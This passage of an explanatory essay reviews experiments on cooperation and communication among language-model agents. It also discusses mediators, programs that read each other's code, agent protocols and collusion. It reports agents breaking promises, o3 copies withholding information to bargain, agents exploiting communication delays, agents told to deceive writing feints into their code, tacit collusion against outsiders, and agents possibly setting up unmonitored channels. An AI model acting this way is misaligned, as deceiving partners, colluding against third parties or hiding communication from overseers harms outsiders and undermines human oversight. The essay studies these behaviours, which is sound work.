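| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 (97%) | 13.5 (98%) | 15.1 (100%) | 15.1 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 (55.5%) | 3.3 (31.5%) | 15.0 (99.5%) | 18.5 (93%) |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 (4.5%) | 12.2 (77.5%) | 19.0 (95%) | 19.0 (95%) |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 (0%) | 1.22 (15.5%) | 5.25 (55.5%) | 5.68 (62%) |
| **Average** | **5.9 (59%)** | **9.5 (70%)** | **14.5 (92%)** | **14.7 (92%)** |

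Seyedin and colleagues count a gift of even one token as cooperation, so the average gift is more informative than the cooperation rate. Public messages more than doubled the average gift. Three of the six models cooperated almost every time without messages but gave only about half their tokens, so messages mainly affected how much they gave. Claude, for example, went from 10 tokens to 20. Half looks like a focal point, as it was for Schelling's pairs, who each claimed exactly half of the $100. Copies of one model are especially likely to choose the same focal point.

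According to Seyedin and colleagues, public messages create norms that the agents then follow, while private messages lead to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. But nobody could enforce the public promises either. A simpler explanation is that a private message reaches only one of four partners, and the other three do not know it exists. An agent willing to give if everyone else does learns much more from four public promises than from private messages. Letting agents send the same private message to all four partners would help separate these explanations.

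Gemini appeared to cooperate less with private messages than in silence (31.5 against 55.5 per cent), but this difference may well be noise. The researchers also ran silent groups of Gemini in a separate experiment with the same rules, where it cooperated 96 per cent of the time. The two silent results differ by about 40 points, more than the apparent effect of private messages. DeepSeek's two silent results, 97 and 64 per cent, differ almost as much. The increases in cooperation by Grok and Qwen under public messages are too large to dismiss as noise.

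### Promises that agents broke

The researchers also compared what agents announced with what they gave. They flagged a statement as deceptive if the gift differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter of the stated amount. Among messages in which Qwen stated an intention, they flagged 33.5 per cent when agents had only public messages and 20.3 per cent when they had both channels. Qwen's rate was far higher than the other models'. Grok rarely gave anything when it had no channel, but when it could communicate it mostly did what it had announced.

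Some of the flagged statements may not have been lies. A second language model converted the vaguer messages into numbers, so a general statement in favour of cooperation could count as a promise of 17.5 tokens. But Qwen also broke promises that named an exact number, which are harder to attribute to this conversion. Despite the unreliable promises, Qwen's copies gave about five tokens on average when they could talk and none when they could not.

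In other runs, a manager could fine or reward the agents. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement with raising Grok's cooperation from 16 per cent, in silence without a manager, to 100 per cent with one. But the managed groups could also talk, and Grok reached 95 per cent with talk alone. Qwen reached 62 per cent with talk alone and between 56 and 76 per cent with talk and a manager. By this measure, enforcement added little to the effect of talk, although it might still have affected how much the agents gave.

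Managers mattered more in some of the mixed groups. Without a manager, Grok and Qwen gave less and less in every group that contained both, and were giving almost nothing by the last round, although all the agents could still talk. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept giving almost everything. These results come from two runs of each group.

In some versions of this game the agents elected their manager, so a private deal could cover votes as well as gifts. The researchers traced deals in which one agent promised a vote and another a reward. The two sides honoured only 18 per cent of them.

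### Whether the content of a message matters

Messages might help because agents understand them, or only because extra text in the prompt changes how a model responds. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested both possibilities with four small open models. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents for ten rounds each, with and without a one-sentence message before every choice. Both agents in a pair were copies of the same model.

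The payoffs were always 5, 3, 1 and 0, arranged to make four different games, three of which matter here: the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game called Harmony. In this stag hunt, cooperating pays 5 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, while the safe action pays 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 otherwise. A player should therefore cooperate if the partner is at least one-third likely to do so. In Harmony, cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, so a selfish player has reason to cooperate even without a promise. The table shows how often agents cooperated with and without messages.

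| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |

Messages helped each model about as much in Harmony as in the stag hunt, although they should have helped much more in the stag hunt if they worked by removing doubt about the partner. Part of the explanation is that, without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched between the two actions every round in all four games. They did so even in Harmony, where one action was always worse, so they were not switching out of suspicion. Lorè and colleagues think a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer could produce the pattern, though they did not test this. Messages largely stopped the switching. Across all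 models and games, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action fell from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

Gemma and Falcon showed no such extreme pattern. They cooperated about as often in the stag hunt without messages as with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised their cooperation by about ten points, which a strict reading of cheap talk theory would not predict.

The researchers then replayed recorded games and replaced only the latest message. One replacement consisted of four unrelated statements, beginning with "The sky is blue." Without letting play continue, they read off the model's probability of cooperating in each round and calculated how likely the model was to change its action. If that probability is *p* in one round and *r* in the next, the two actions differ with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

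For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the chance of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the unrelated statements lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the reductions were about the same, at 4.4 points with the real message and 4.8 with the unrelated statements. Some of the reduction therefore came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

But the same unrelated statements made all four models switch more often when the prompt presented them as a message from the partner. Compared with unrelated statements presented this way, a real message reduced switching by 21 points in Qwen and by between 5 and 10 points in the others. The models thus respond to what a partner says. They also interpret messages according to the partner's last move. When the partner had just cooperated, Gemma was more likely to switch after a selfish announcement than after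 a friendly one, and the reverse was true when the partner had just defected.

These replays concern steadiness. They do not show how much cooperation would have risen if the agents had exchanged nonsense from the start, because the rest of each recorded history still contained real messages and the actions that followed them. They do show why a comparison of silence with speech needs a third group of agents that receive text of similar length with no useful content, just as drug trials need a placebo group.

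### Agents that do not help

A failure to cooperate is easier to interpret when agents can talk freely and have no reason not to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents under these conditions. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for any piece and send any piece they had, as often as they liked and without penalty, and the sender kept a copy. A public directory listed who held what. All agents were instructed in the prompt to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

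A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, always answering and always submitting finished tasks. The table compares eight models, each averaged over five runs, with that ceiling. In the second column, the system sent all requests automatically, so the agents mainly had to answer. In the third, it answered all requests automatically, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automatic | Answers automatic |
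|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent when it did not need replies from its copies, so it could evidently do the work. It did badly because the copies withheld information. In the private notes that agents wrote before acting, o3 often described the pieces of information as bargaining chips and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause, but here they match what the agents did.

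The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in normal play but did much worse when the system made the requests automatically. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it or changed how it treated them.

The copies of o3 shared a language, a free channel, a common instruction and the same training, but still did not cooperate well. Shared training can evidently give every agent in a group the same bad habit. If every agent treats information as something to trade, each waits for the others to go first. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the ceiling. Giving the best procedure in the prompt raised o3's output by 83 per cent and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's.

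Sending a piece neither raised nor lowered the sender's own revenue, so a purely selfish agent would have been indifferent and the agents faced no social dilemma. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the temptation to defect, but it clearly shows cooperation failing even when agents could talk freely.

### Agreement without negotiation

Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of everyone's current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents exchanged no arguments or proposals. They also had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, as Öz (2026) reports in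 *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

Most models tended to follow it anyway. Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the majority pulls. Suppose 60 per cent of the group holds the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then chooses it 55 per cent of the time, and the majority shrinks. With β = 1 the figure is about 60 per cent, and the majority roughly holds its own. With β = 3 it is 77 per cent, so the majority grows, which makes the next agent still more likely to join it. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be about 2 in a group of 50 and 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

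In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority strongly enough for agreement to be practical at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

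De Marzo and colleagues related these limits to the models' general ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis, argues that the limit depends on how well a model can tell which opinion is in the majority. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models in simple counting tasks. No agent in this experiment gained by agreeing, so it shows coordination but not cooperation. De Marzo told Öz that the results reveal "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

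In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues studied a case closer to Lewis's. Agents met in pairs and each picked a name from a list, earning a reward if the names matched. Each agent knew only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use a single name, much as Zollman's neighbours settled on signals. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even where single agents had shown no initial preference. Every match earned the same reward whatever the name, but the models' training may have made some names easier to converge on.

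### When agents see each other's moves late

Observation can sustain cooperation only if it is fast enough. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma continuously for 60 seconds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent could change its action every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay. The agents sent no messages, so the delay applied only to their actions. The researchers ran ten trials per model at each delay, using GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every agent the same highly agreeable personality.

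Both models cooperated most when there was no delay. With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, they exploited each other much more. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it. The increase in exploitation fits the theory of repeated games, in which punishment deters less the later it comes.

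Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 or 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues think that slow retaliation made long chains of revenge less likely, and a simple simulated player that mostly copied its partner's last move produced the same pattern. The game's 60-second length may also have contributed. With a 20-second delay, a defection at the start becomes visible at 20 seconds, the reply at 40, and the answer to that reply at 60, when the game is over. Messages might have helped, since an agent could have warned its partner before its retaliation became visible, but the experiment did not include them.

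### What silent models already share

Giving agents different human languages is one way to reduce what they share. *FAIRGAME* (2025), by Alessio Buscemi and colleagues, is a program for running the same games on different models in different languages. The researchers ran the games on four models in five languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The program stores a language for each agent, so it can in principle prompt the two players in different languages. In a later study, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), the agents also sent each other one message before every round.

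Such experiments can show whether the wording or language of a prompt changes what a model does. They cannot create a pair of agents that lack a common language, because large models learn many languages together. An agent with instructions in Arabic can usually understand a message in French. Changing the language also does not remove what a model has learned about the prisoner's dilemma.

Leaving out a game's name does not remove a model's knowledge of it. Lorè and colleagues did not name their games, but their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, as did Nishimoto and colleagues. Axelrod used the same numbers in his tournaments, and many textbooks have repeated them. A model may recognise the game from the numbers alone and produce the standard answer.

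Another part of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment suggests that what a model has read can strongly influence its play. Before a public goods game, they had agents play shorter games that reward defection. After each game, another model wrote two or three sentences of advice, often recommending defection from the first round, which the researchers added to the agents' next prompt. Agents with this advice stopped contributing sooner than agents that had played no earlier games. In 62 per cent of the reasoning the researchers examined, the agents carried over a pessimistic lesson from the earlier games. When neutral remarks replaced the advice, that share fell below 5 per cent. If a few sentences of game theory can have this effect, a model playing without messages may also be repeating what it has read about the game, whether it defects or cooperates.

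Copies of one model could also cooperate because each expects the other to decide as it does. Seyedin and colleagues found little sign of such reasoning. They told some agents that they were playing with AI systems and others that they were playing with people, and five of the six models behaved almost the same in both cases. Revealing the models' names in mixed groups also made no difference. But all these groups could talk and had an elected manager, and most already cooperated nearly all the time, so there was little room for beliefs about the other players to raise cooperation further. Copies can also match each other without recognising each other, because the same prompt tends to produce the same answer.

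For a stronger test, experimenters could pass every message through a random code that differs for each pair of agents, so that "stag" arrives as a meaningless string, and see whether the agents learn to use the code. They could also invent games that do not resemble published ones, and pair models trained on separate collections of text. The first two changes are easy, but the third is much harder because training a capable language model takes an enormous amount of human writing, most of it by people who already knew how to promise, threaten and trade.

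## Whether cooperative AI needs a communication channel, 2020–2026

Language-model agents already have a language, so the engineers who deploy them have to decide whether the agents may send each other messages, who else can read those messages, and what to build instead of a channel or alongside it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) lists communication as one of four capabilities that agents need to cooperate, along with understanding other agents, making commitments that hold, and building institutions such as norms and courts.

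In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, expects agents that share a goal to coordinate better as they get better at communicating. But it warns that conflict between agents with different goals may get worse as agents become more capable, and so may collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

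### What could replace a message

A message can report private information, select one of several equilibria, commit the speaker to an action, or identify the speaker. Reporting private information is the hardest of these to do without a message. Suppose a self-driving car detects debris just beyond a bend. The car behind may infer a hazard from the sudden braking, but it cannot use the first car's record or a default rule to work out which lane is clear.

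Even without messages, an agent's past choices are evidence of what it wants. However, an agent that expects others to draw conclusions from its behaviour may act to mislead them. Watching a group can also show whether it enforces its rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2019 study by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that even "silly rules" with no direct effect on payoffs can help groups adapt, because they give members more to observe about each other.

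A designer can sometimes change the rules so that agents no longer gain by lying. Suppose two agents bid for an hour of computer time that is worth 10 to the first and 7 to the second. The higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. If both bid what the hour is worth to them, the first wins and pays 7. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price, because the price is the other agent's bid, and a bid below 7 would lose the hour. The second could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. Each agent therefore does best by bidding honestly. The seller doesn't need to trust the bidders, but they still have to communicate their bids.

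Agents can settle on the same equilibrium without exchanging messages if their defaults match. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but a more capable model would also block the road if it followed the wrong country's rule.

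Drivers who share neither a default nor a channel can still rely on a traffic light. It shows one driver red and the other green, and each does best by obeying it if the other does too. They don't have to communicate with each other, but both must know what the colours mean.

### Contracts and mediators

Talk cannot solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that a conditional commitment can. If a player commits to cooperating unconditionally, its partner gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. If the player commits to cooperating if and only if its partner does, the partner gets 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it cooperates.

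Some American states have made a commitment of this kind in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member promises its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes nationally, if enough other states promise the same.

A contract can also work by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player never gains more than 2 points by defecting instead of cooperating. If a court fines every defector 3 points, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The players must write the contract in a language the court understands. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, can replace the court, but only if a computer can check whether the terms have been met. Hughes's learning agents formed alliances only when the game itself enforced their contracts in this way.

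A mediator can achieve the same result with less communication. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators that act for any player who asks them to. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma follows a published rule: if both players delegate their choice to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. The table gives a player's payoffs.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
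|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single meeting without sending each other a message. Each still has to send the mediator one request, understand its rule and trust it to follow that rule.

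### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz showed that players don't need a mediator if each hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call this setup an open-source game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by switching programs while the others kept theirs.

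Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma submit this program: "Cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one. Otherwise defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court or reputation enforces cooperation.

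The program works like Robson's secret handshake, except that impostors cannot fake it, because the signal is the text of the program that will make the choice. A player can send the right signal only by submitting a program that cooperates.

Exact matching is fragile, however. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. Suppose there are *n* equally natural ways to write the program and each player picks one at random. They match with probability 1/*n*, so each expects

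3/*n* + 1(1 − 1/*n*) = 1 + 2/*n*

With ten versions to choose from, that is 1.2 points, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. To do better, the players must settle on the exact text beforehand, by talking or by relying on a precedent.

Agents may also disagree about which program text to use. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, as long as each program finds the text it expects in the other. These payoffs can be unequal, as in repeated play. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

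### Proofs and simulations

A program can avoid this fragility by checking what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. FairBot, for example, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955 to show that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other.

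1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
3. The formal system in which the FairBots search can itself prove step 2, that is, "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove a sentence of this form, it can also prove *P*.
5. So *P* has a proof, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

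The two programs can differ in wording and layout. FairBot is safe from exploitation as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other program will. But it cannot achieve cooperation with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. That program defects because FairBot's text is different, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well.

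Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method in 2019 that needs no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Without the random element, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If *ε* is 0.1, the chain of simulations has an average length of ten. The chain always ends in cooperation, and each program copies the next, so they all cooperate.

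A rival that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, which is much less than 3. A subtler rival might defect only occasionally. Each rare defection gains it 2 points, but with probability 1 − *ε* the simulation also produces a defection, which loses it 3. The rival therefore gains nothing by defecting if 3(1 − *ε*) is at least 2, that is, if *ε* is at most 1/3. This condition has the same form as the one for tit for tat, except that a simulated meeting replaces an earlier real one.

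All of these programs rely on communication. The players exchange texts and need something in common to use them. Simulation requires a programming language that both sides can run, and FairBot also requires a logic in which both can reason about programs. Exact matching requires the least understanding, since a program can compare two texts symbol by symbol without interpreting either, but the texts must be identical.

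Some outside system must also guarantee that the program a player discloses is the one that will run. Without that guarantee, a player could disclose a cooperative program and run a different one, so the disclosed code would be cheap talk. Trusted hardware, which can verify what a computer is running, might provide the guarantee for ordinary programs. It helps less with a large neural network, because nobody can reliably work out how the network will behave from its billions of parameters.

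### Language models as readers of code

Language models can write programs that are easier to inspect than the models themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can also understand such programs. They took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 87.6 per cent correctly. When they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with a random string, its score fell only to 84.2 per cent, so it was mostly following the logic of the programs. Many other models did well only if they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small scored 40.2 per cent, worse than chance, when it answered immediately and 79.7 per cent when it reasoned first.

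These scores are impressive for models released by 2025, but errors matter more when cooperation is risky. Suppose half of all strangers in the stag hunt are trustworthy, and an agent that reads their code judges both kinds correctly 88 per cent of the time. When it judges a stranger trustworthy, it has an 88 per cent chance of being right, barely above the 87.5 per cent it needs to hunt stag. The test was also easier than a real open-source game, in which the partner's program reacts to the code it reads.

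Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played games against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches they could read each other's code and write new programs. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever their opponent takes a coin of their colour.

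The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly. Disclosing code did not stop agents from trying to mislead, but it may have helped their opponents defend themselves. Because the agents met repeatedly, the results cannot show whether reading code would secure cooperation in a single meeting, as Tennenholtz's theory predicts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention one of the few earlier experiments, in which reinforcement learning agents that could inspect each other's inner workings did not settle on cooperation.

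*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* treats language models as approximate interpreters, which estimate what a program will do without proving it. These interpreters tolerate differences in wording that would make exact matching fail, but their estimates can be wrong in a way that a proof cannot.

### What agent protocols leave open

Companies have meanwhile standardised the channel. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced in 2025, gives agents a common format for describing their skills, handing each other tasks and reporting progress. With A2A, a travel-planning agent built by one company can find a booking agent built by another and ask it to book a hotel room.

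A working channel with a common format does not guarantee a shared language. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents from different organisations may use the same field names, status flags and units with different operational meanings. For example, a seller's agent might mark an order "complete" when the goods leave the warehouse, and a buyer's agent might read this as "delivered". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that agents must recognise when they need to coordinate and about what, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

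An agent can send a correctly formatted message that claims skills it lacks or reports progress it hasn't made. Whether the recipient should believe the message depends on the sender's incentives and on what the recipient can check.

A lasting identity would at least let agents keep track of who has lied. The Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) describes a proposal by five Google DeepMind researchers to give every agent a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to an accountable owner. The researchers acknowledge that such a system does not yet exist on the necessary scale and that others can copy or forge identifiers. Even a genuine identifier shows only who sent a message. An owner might also replace the model behind it, and the new model would inherit a good reputation it had not earned.

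A channel can also harm the agent's own user. Developers usually train language models to serve one user in one context, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that such models do not reliably keep information from different parties separate. A buyer's agent that can talk freely might reveal the highest price the buyer would pay.

These gaps matter less when one agent carries out another's instructions. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, as Hobbes's covenanters and Hume's farmers do.

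### Public, private and absent channels

A channel that helps its users cooperate may hurt people who are not on it. In the auction described above, suppose the two bidders can exchange private messages and the second agrees to bid nothing. The first still wins the hour but pays 0 instead of 7, and the seller loses the difference. The second bidder would have lost anyway, so it gives up nothing by keeping its word, and cheap talk is enough for the plan to work. To prevent this while keeping bids honest, the designer could let each bidder communicate only with the seller.

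If the seller could read the bidders' messages, it could refuse to sell or set a minimum price. Public channels can therefore protect outsiders. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, they also raised contributions much more than private channels did. But public channels protect outsiders only if the outsiders can act on what they read. In the 1990s the US Justice Department accused airlines of using a shared fare database to negotiate price increases by announcing future fares and withdrawing them if rivals didn't follow. Passengers who noticed could do little except pay the higher fares or not fly.

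Removing the channel doesn't reliably protect outsiders either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they converge by observing each other's actions. Pricing programs colluded tacitly in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence of collusion between fairly simple systems in real markets. A ban on messages would still let such programs watch each other's prices, and it would prevent self-driving cars from warning each other about debris.

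*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that skill at cheap talk may favour cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good. That protects the agents on the channel, but the seller in the auction cannot escape the bidders' agreement by ignoring the channel. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that cooperation can harm those it excludes, but hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually benefit people overall. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The argument is weaker when only one side improves, for example when sellers have capable agents and their customers do not.

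*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a September 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers quoted in The Indian Express, recommends that designers give agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. It argues that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up unmonitored ones.

The researchers who proposed permanent identifiers concede that monitoring every interaction between agents could be too expensive. A monitor also has to understand what it reads, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* predicts that people will often be unable to interpret messages between machines directly. If designers can watch only some channels closely, those between agents that are supposed to compete, such as rival bidders, are a sensible place to start.
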